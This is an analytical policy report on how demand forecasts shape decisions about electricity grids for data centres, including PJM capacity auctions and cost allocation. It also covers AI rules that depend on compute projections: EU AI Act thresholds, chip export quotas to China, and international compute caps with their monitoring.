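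Critics, including state officials and environmental groups, objected mainly to how the department estimated supply. It assumed that about 104 GW of plants would close as announced but counted few new plants beyond those nearly complete. Owners often delay closures when prices rise, and developers finish many early-stage projects, so this method exaggerates a shortage even if the demand forecast is right.

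The data-centre half of the estimate has held up better. Berkeley Lab's main forecast, published a year later, implies that data centres' average demand will rise by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. Their peak demand would rise by a similar amount, because data centres run fairly steadily. But demand rose by less than 5 GW in 2025, so reaching Berkeley Lab's figure would require growth of about 9.5 GW a year from 2026 to 2030, twice the 2025 increase.

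### PJM's record capacity prices

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 13 states and Washington, DC. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, then pays power plants, through capacity auctions, to be available. The last offer needed to meet the requirement sets the price for all the capacity PJM buys, so a small increase in the forecast can raise that price.

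Suppose a grid needs 100,000 MW of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt-day, so customers pay $3.65 billion a year. If a higher forecast adds 5,000 MW and the last plants needed raise the price of all capacity to $300, customers pay $11.5 billion. A 5% increase in forecast demand more than triples the bill, and customers will have paid the higher price even if the additional data centres never open.

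PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. Each later auction has reached a price cap of about $330. PJM (2026) announced that the most recent auction, in July 2026, secured 138,318 MW for 2028–2029. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the shortfall in reserves had grown. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that the system was failing to do this and warned of an "intervention doom loop".

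The company that monitors PJM's market for regulators attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres, including $6.3 billion from the latest one (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Data centres made up a smaller share, 9%, of PJM's total wholesale costs, which were $56.7 billion so far that year, up 46% (Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). The two shares aren't directly comparable because capacity is only one part of wholesale costs.

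PJM has revised its forecast both up and down. *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report, describes the January 2025 forecast that summer peak demand would rise by about 70 GW in 15 years, to 220 GW. The record was 165 GW, set in 2006. Later in 2025, PJM estimated that data centres could add as much as about 30 GW of demand by 2030. That increase would be more than 60% of the growth in average US data-centre demand that Berkeley Lab forecasts from 2025 to 2030, in a region with about a fifth of the country's people. A large share is plausible because PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, but this share is very large.

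To avoid counting projects twice, PJM began requiring utilities to give standard information on how likely each large project was to open and when. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast for the next several years, partly because it had vetted projects more strictly. The July auction still reached the cap. In August PJM warned that data centres alone could add 70 GW of demand by 2038, as much as it had forecast in 2025 for all customers over 15 years (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Stricter vetting can remove weak projects from the near-term forecast, but demand in the 2030s remains uncertain.

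In November 2026 the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centres out of the demand forecast. They argued that going ahead threatened reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Removing data centres would lower the amount of capacity that PJM buys for everyone, but the data centres would still draw power once they opened, so the proposal makes sense only if they bring their own supply or agree to cut their use during a shortage.

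### Choosing how much to build

A forecast doesn't tell a planner how much to build, because building too little and too much rarely cost the same. Operations researchers solve this as the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit too many. The last unit is worth adding as long as the chance that someone will need it, times Cu, exceeds the chance that it will sit idle, times Co. The planner should stop at the point where the two are equal:

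**Probability that demand is no higher than capacity = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)**

If a shortage costs three times as much as an excess, the planner should build to the 75th percentile of the demand forecast (3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75), which leaves a one-in-four chance of falling short. If the two costs are equal, the planner should build to the median.

The table applies the rule to an invented forecast with a median of 6 GW and shows how many gigawatts to build. The errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The forecast has a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of actual demand in the first case, and within a factor of 2 in the second.

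| Cost of shortage compared with excess | Percentile | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 25th | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Equal | 50th | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Three times | 75th | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Nine times | 90th | 10.1 | 14.6 |

The range matters as much as the central forecast. If a planner believes the narrow range and builds 7.9 GW, but the wide range is correct, that capacity will cover demand only up to the 65th percentile. With scenarios that have no probabilities, such as DSIT's, planners can't calculate a percentile. The UK's 5 GW gap is based on the highest demand, and may be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on costs that DSIT did not estimate.

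The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission has started to prepare for a range of outcomes by hiring consultants to model PJM's prices and reliability under different combinations of supply and demand. It published their study in September 2026 (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission). To choose among plans, it would still need to weigh the combinations by likelihood and estimate what each mistake would cost.

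Rough figures for a power grid show how to choose which percentile of a demand forecast to build to. At PJM's price cap, one megawatt of spare capacity costs about $120,000 a year. Suppose that without it customers would lose power for 40 hours a year, and that they value electricity at $12,000 per megawatt-hour. They would lose $480,000, or $360,000 after subtracting the $120,000 saved by not building. That net loss is three times the cost of an unneeded megawatt, so the grid should build to the 75th percentile. If a data centre would accept those interruptions for $6,000 per megawatt-hour, the net loss falls to $120,000, and building to the median is enough. NESO found that some developers would accept an interruptible connection if it let them open sooner, although flexibility isn't a priority for all of them.

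The rule assumes that the cost per megawatt of a shortage or an excess doesn't depend on its size, and that the planner decides only once. Large blackouts cost more per megawatt than small ones, which is a reason to build more, but the chance to add capacity later is a reason to build less now.

### Who pays for each mistake

The rule works only if the decision-maker counts everyone's costs, and the parties in an electricity forecast face very different costs. Five-year contracts for AI computing cost about $10–19 million a year per megawatt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a tenth of the lower figure is profit, an AI company loses about $1 million a year for each megawatt of power it lacks. Keeping a spare megawatt available costs $120,000. Even if the company paid that itself, it should reserve enough for the 89th percentile of its own demand. If it can withdraw a request for free,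 requesting too much costs it nothing, so it should request as much as it might ever use. We should therefore expect inflated connection queues even if companies are sensible and honest.

A regulated utility also has reason to prefer a high forecast, because it usually earns a return on what it builds, and regulators and customers blame it for blackouts. Households can face higher bills if the utility builds too much, and shortages or price spikes if it builds too little. Owners of existing power plants gain from a high forecast because it raises the price they receive in a capacity auction, whether or not the new data centres open.

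### Deposits, minimum payments and staged building

Utilities and regulators can move some of these costs back to the companies that cause them. The simplest method is a deposit. Suppose a developer wants 500 MW, applies to three utilities and must pay each a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, which it loses if it withdraws. Withdrawing two applications would cost it $50 million. At a profit of $1 million a year per megawatt, it would earn that back in just over five weeks, so it would still apply to all three if that got it connected more than five weeks sooner. A deposit of this size would discourage developers without financing more than it would discourage large technology companies.

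Minimum-payment contracts are a milder form of take-or-pay. AEP Ohio's rules, for example, require new large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. If a utility spends $1 billion on a connection for 500 MW and the data centre uses only 100 MW, a data centre that pays in proportion to its use covers $200 million and other customers pay $800 million. With an 85% minimum, the data centre covers $850 million and other customers pay $150 million.

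The best evidence that such rules change what developers request comes from AEP Ohio, where the queue shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW. The contracts are too new to have gone through a downturn, so AEP Ohio's experience does not show how well they protect households. A contract can also fail in court, as in the Washington default, or because the customer goes bankrupt. A utility can reduce the bankruptcy risk by requiring cash or a bank guarantee for part of the minimum payment.

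In July 2026 Ofgem, the UK's energy regulator, proposed new requirements to stop speculative projects from taking scarce grid capacity. In the US, PJM has asked federal regulators to approve a "backstop" auction to fill its shortfall, but it says the plan's success depends on states protecting customers from cost shifts. PJM runs the wholesale market, but state regulators decide how utilities divide the cost between households and data centres.

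Building in stages limits the size of a mistake rather than shifting its cost to someone else. Suppose a site will need either 300 or 1,000 MW, with equal probability, and capacity costs $1 million per megawatt. Building everything now costs $1 billion. Building 300 MW now and adding the other 700 MW only if needed, at a 20% higher price, costs $300 million plus a 50% chance of another $840 million. That averages $720 million, which is $280 million less than building everything now. A delay would matter only if the larger demand arrives, which has a 50% chance, so building in stages is the better choice unless that delay would cost more than $560 million.

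New data centres take seven years to reach full demand, which gives planners time to build in stages. A utility can also pay early for the parts of the second stage that take longest to obtain, such as land, permits and transformers. These cost much less than the whole project, and having them ready shortens the delay if demand arrives. Building in stages is harder for a long power line, because building it with half the capacity and adding a second line later can cost almost twice as much as building it at full size. In that case a planner needs a good long-range forecast, or a customer willing to pay for the unused half.

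## AI rules that depend on compute projections

Regulators rely on compute projections too, though they rarely publish them. A law that applies above a fixed amount of computing power depends on a guess about how many AI models will reach that amount, and an export quota depends on a guess about how many chips a country needs. Officials can change a number in a law far more easily than they can move a power line. Until they correct a wrong number, the law may cover models that nobody worries about and miss some that it should cover.

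### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers must notify the European Commission of such models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or have a model withdrawn, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A US executive order, since revoked, set a similar reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

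The EU's compute threshold is fixed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold every 20 months. The number of models the law covers therefore depends on how long that growth lasts.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It projects the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and training time, assumes that the other models' training compute is distributed below that maximum as it has been historically, and counts the models above each threshold. The table gives the cumulative number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP.

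| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The aggressive count for 2030 is almost nine times the conservative one, even after the researchers lowered spending in the median and aggressive scenarios because the training runs would otherwise have needed an implausible amount of power.

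Actual counts are too old to test most of this. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, when it had 33 entries. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, compared with a forecast of 10 such models by the start of 2026. Eight others have no estimate, and the list doesn't cover the second half of 2025, so the forecast may still have been right.

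Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 but could not rule out another 22, which puts the true number between 33 and 55. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. Of the 25 listed models with estimates, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold.

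France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision combined with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. One recommendation is to raise the threshold to 10^26. Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 models will have passed that level by the start of 2027, roughly as many as had passed 10^25 by mid-2025, so the change would postpone the problem by about 18 months.

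Raising the threshold also conflicts with its purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute thresholds as a trigger for pausing AI development, notes that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A regulator who wants to keep covering models of the same ability would therefore have to lower the threshold over time, and would need projections of algorithmic progress. One who wants to supervise the same number of models would have to raise it, and would need projections of spending on training. The EU has not said which goal it is pursuing.

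The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. In February 2026 it listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in May, mostly to postpone rules for other kinds of AI system, and the 10^25 threshold was still in force in September.

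### How inference weakens the thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that counting training compute alone will stop working as companies spend more on inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he cites research suggesting that giving a model ten times as much compute to work on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more training. His rule of thumb, which takes a value between those two, can be written as:

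**Effective training compute = T × m^0.7**

Here T is the compute used in training and m is the factor by which inference per task has increased. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would match one trained at the threshold by using 27 times as much inference per task. With 10,000 times as much, it would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If extra inference is worth less, with an exponent of 0.5, matching the threshold model would take 100 times as much.

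Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, so developers couldn't improve an old model simply by running it 10,000 times longer. But he notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. He wrote when reports suggested that growth in training compute had stalled, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 22 times the training compute of GPT-4. His argument about inference requires only that some developers prefer to run a small model for longer, not that training stalls.

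Inference demand also affects how many models exceed the compute threshold. If customers want far more inference than forecasters expect, developers will have fewer chips for training, so fewer models will exceed the threshold, while those below it become more capable. The official count would then make risk appear to be growing slowly when it was growing fast.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU and UK regimes and the revoked American order attach no obligations to inference. Ord explains that inference is difficult to include in a threshold because the same model could exceed it for one customer and not for another. The law would have to regulate uses instead of models. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long inference, but concedes that this would be more complicated and harder to apply. Ansari still thinks a training threshold is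 useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

### Export quotas

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped AI chip exports to most countries. Close allies faced no limit, and China remained almost entirely barred from buying the chips. A typical country under the cap could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies had to comply.

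A quota of that kind depends on projections of both the world's chip stock and how people will use the chips. If the stock grew tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027, as Dean expected, a fixed quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.5% of the world's compute to 0.05%. By Epoch AI's capacity estimates for requests of 25,000 input tokens, that many chips running without pause could serve about 3 million software engineers who each use 1 million output tokens a day, or 120,000 who each use 25 million. Epoch AI gives those two usage levels as the ends of its range for engineers, so officials could not have known whether the quota was generous or severely restrictive.

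US policy on AI chip exports to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the United States halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In January 2026 it began considering applications to export the more powerful H200 case by case, and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports of the H200. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chip to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

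Nobody has a good measure of Chinese demand for these chips. The table counts each new chip as one H100 and compares three figures with the 1.12 million chips that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) attributes to Chinese owners. The licence figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and the other two come from AsiaOne.

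| | Chips | Compared with China's existing stock |
|---|---|---|
| US licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | Over 879,000 | 78% |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | 54% |
| Delivered, if all ten approved buyers received 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% |

The licences can overstate demand because a buyer loses little by asking for more than it needs. The records list them as approved but not shipped, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Deliveries show only the minimum that Chinese companies wanted, because Beijing withheld approval for large imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

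The figures are also hard to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had been part of those sales, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the count is too high.

Both sides of the export control debate rely on forecasts of China's own chip production. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April that the United States was wrong to give up the Chinese market. Export controls mainly cost American companies revenue if Chinese factories will soon meet local demand. Otherwise, each H200 adds computing power that China could not get elsewhere. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing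 refused the chips to build demand for domestic ones. If he is right, the refusal reflects industrial policy and is weak evidence about whether domestic supply is sufficient.

The unit used to measure compute matters as much as the forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. It projects that China's share in gigawatts will rise to about 15% by 2031, which would be less than 7% in H100-equivalents if Chinese chips stay as inefficient as they are now. Opponents of exports could cite the 15% as proof that China is catching up, and supporters could cite it as proof that controls don't work, even though the computing power behind it would have grown much less than either argument suggests.

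A country can also use compute that it doesn't own. Dean estimated that China used about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and that about a third of this was in other countries, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. That is at least four times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China, so Chinese demand for rented compute may be far larger than the exports politicians had been debating.

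### Caps and monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals by researchers for international agreements that would cap training runs or require inspections of large chip stocks. The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest proposal would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. The thousandfold spread in caps reflects different projections of how much compute it will take to train a dangerous model.

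That projection determines which methods of inspection would work. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. If chips run at 40% of their rated speed, as Dean assumes, 10,000 H100s would take about nine months to perform 10^26 operations, one month for 10^25 and three days for 10^24. An agreement that capped training at 10^26 could rely on satellites if inspectors looked often enough. If better algorithms then reduced the dangerous amount to 10^24, violators could use a site that satellites might miss and finish before anyone arrived. A limit of 16 H100s would leave room for error, because that many chips would need about five years for the same run, but it would also cover universities and small companies.

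Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites becomes impractical before the other parts of enforcement do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Excluding chips it attributes to China, about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners, enough to fill more than 300 sites of 10,000 chips each.

### What a wrong inference share does to research compute

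Forecasts of AI progress also shape these rules, because they tell governments how soon they might need a cap. Many of them start with a company's total compute and subtract what it needs to serve customers. The remainder is available for training and experiments:

**Compute left for research = total × (1 − share used to serve customers)**

In Dean's scenario, the leading company has 15–20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. It uses 13% of them to serve customers, 35% for research experiments, and most of the rest for training and generating data. The table assumes a total of 15 million and varies only the share used to serve customers, with the other uses shrinking in proportion. The last column shows how much later the company would reach the research compute Dean forecast if its compute kept growing 3.4-fold a year.

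| Share serving customers | Left for research (millions) | Of which experiments (millions) | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, Dean's forecast | 13.1 | 5.3 | | |
| 33%, his estimate for 2024 | 10.1 | 4.0 | −23% | About 2.5 months |
| 60% | 6.0 | 2.4 | −54% | About 7.5 months |

If the company kept its 2024 split, it would have almost a quarter less compute for research than forecast. An error of the same size matters more when the customers' share is high. If the forecast underestimates that share by ten percentage points, research gets 11% less compute than expected when the predicted share was 13%, and 50% less when it was 80%.

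These estimated delays are probably too long, since revenue from customers pays for chips. A company that serves more customers can afford more chips, and would need 19.5 million in total instead of 15 million to do as much research at a 33% share. But if AI systems do much of the research themselves, as Dean expects, having less compute for experiments would also slow later progress and lengthen the delay.

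A treaty might cap research compute and exempt inference so that customers aren't affected. But generating training data and running AI research assistants are also inference, and in Dean's forecast they take 26% of the company's compute, on top of the 13% that serves customers. Exempting all inference would therefore exempt 39% of the company's compute, or almost 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million, and would leave much of the automated research outside the cap.

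### Rules that can survive a bad forecast

Governments can rely less on projections by tying limits to something they can measure. An export quota could be a percentage of the chips in existence instead of a fixed number. If officials expect the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and it grows 3.4-fold, their projection will be too low by a factor of about 3.5 after three years. Estimates of the existing stock are usually good to within a factor of two. But a percentage quota still wouldn't be based on what a country needs. It would also let a rival buy more whenever the United States built more, which is the opposite of what supporters of export controls want.

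The EU could use the same approach by covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's median forecast is 11 such models in 2030, with a range from 3 to 56. These figures count only one year's releases, whereas the 235 models above 10^26 include all earlier ones, but a regulator with a fixed number of staff could handle even 56. However, models would drop off the list without becoming any safer as the largest runs grew. Developers would also have trouble knowing whether the law applied to them, because that would depend on their competitors' secret training runs.

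A simpler option is to revise the threshold on a schedule. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation, but sets no timetable or formula for doing so. If the compute used in leading training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, an annual review would keep the threshold within a factor of five of its intended level, while a review every three years would let it drift by a factor of almost 100. An automatic annual increase would avoid a political fight over each revision, but the rule would again depend on a projection. If officials raised the threshold 4.6-fold a year and training compute only doubled annually, the threshold would be 12 times too high after three years.

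Companies object to frequent changes because they plan training runs months ahead, and Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as a test of whether a law can adapt and still be predictable. American export policy shows how disruptive unscheduled changes can be. In 19 months the government banned a chip, allowed it again, licensed a better one and restricted foreign data centres, while hundreds of thousands of chips piled up in Hong Kong. A revision announced a year ahead and applied only to training runs that start after it takes effect would be much less disruptive.

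Lawmakers can also replace a single compute threshold with tiers. Developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP might only have to notify the regulator and pass a short set of tests, with the full obligations applying above 10^26. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, as many as 31 would have been in the lighter tier. Errors in estimating training compute would matter less, since a model on the wrong side of a threshold would face slightly too much or too little scrutiny instead of all or none. Where to set the thresholds depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one. Tiers would make the law more complicated, and some developers would keep their training compute just below a threshold.

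Every projection in this section would improve if large AI companies had to report each quarter how many chip-hours they used for serving customers, generating data, experiments and training. Regulators would then know the inference share, which outsiders can only place between roughly 30% and 70%, and could see when it changed. The EU is not moving toward such a requirement. The Commission gave low priority to rules on energy reporting in the same plan in which it promised to review the threshold.

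Companies would have good reasons to object. Competitors could combine the figures with published revenue to estimate what it costs a company to serve a customer and how much it is spending on its next model. A regulator could publish only totals, but there are so few large companies that each could still work out a good deal about the others. Privacy is a more serious concern if regulators ask for details of individual requests, which quarterly totals don't require. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests affects users directly, unlike monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is far less developed than the technology.

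Rules based on reported compute need someone to check the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing thresholds depend on figures that companies report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent way to verify them. Ansari rates 20 techniques for monitoring or controlling inference and finds that companies already sell or use the technology behind 15 of them, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Audits also take staff, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Cloud providers could supply a cheaper check, because they bill for the chip-hours that their customers report. Companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, would still need an auditor.
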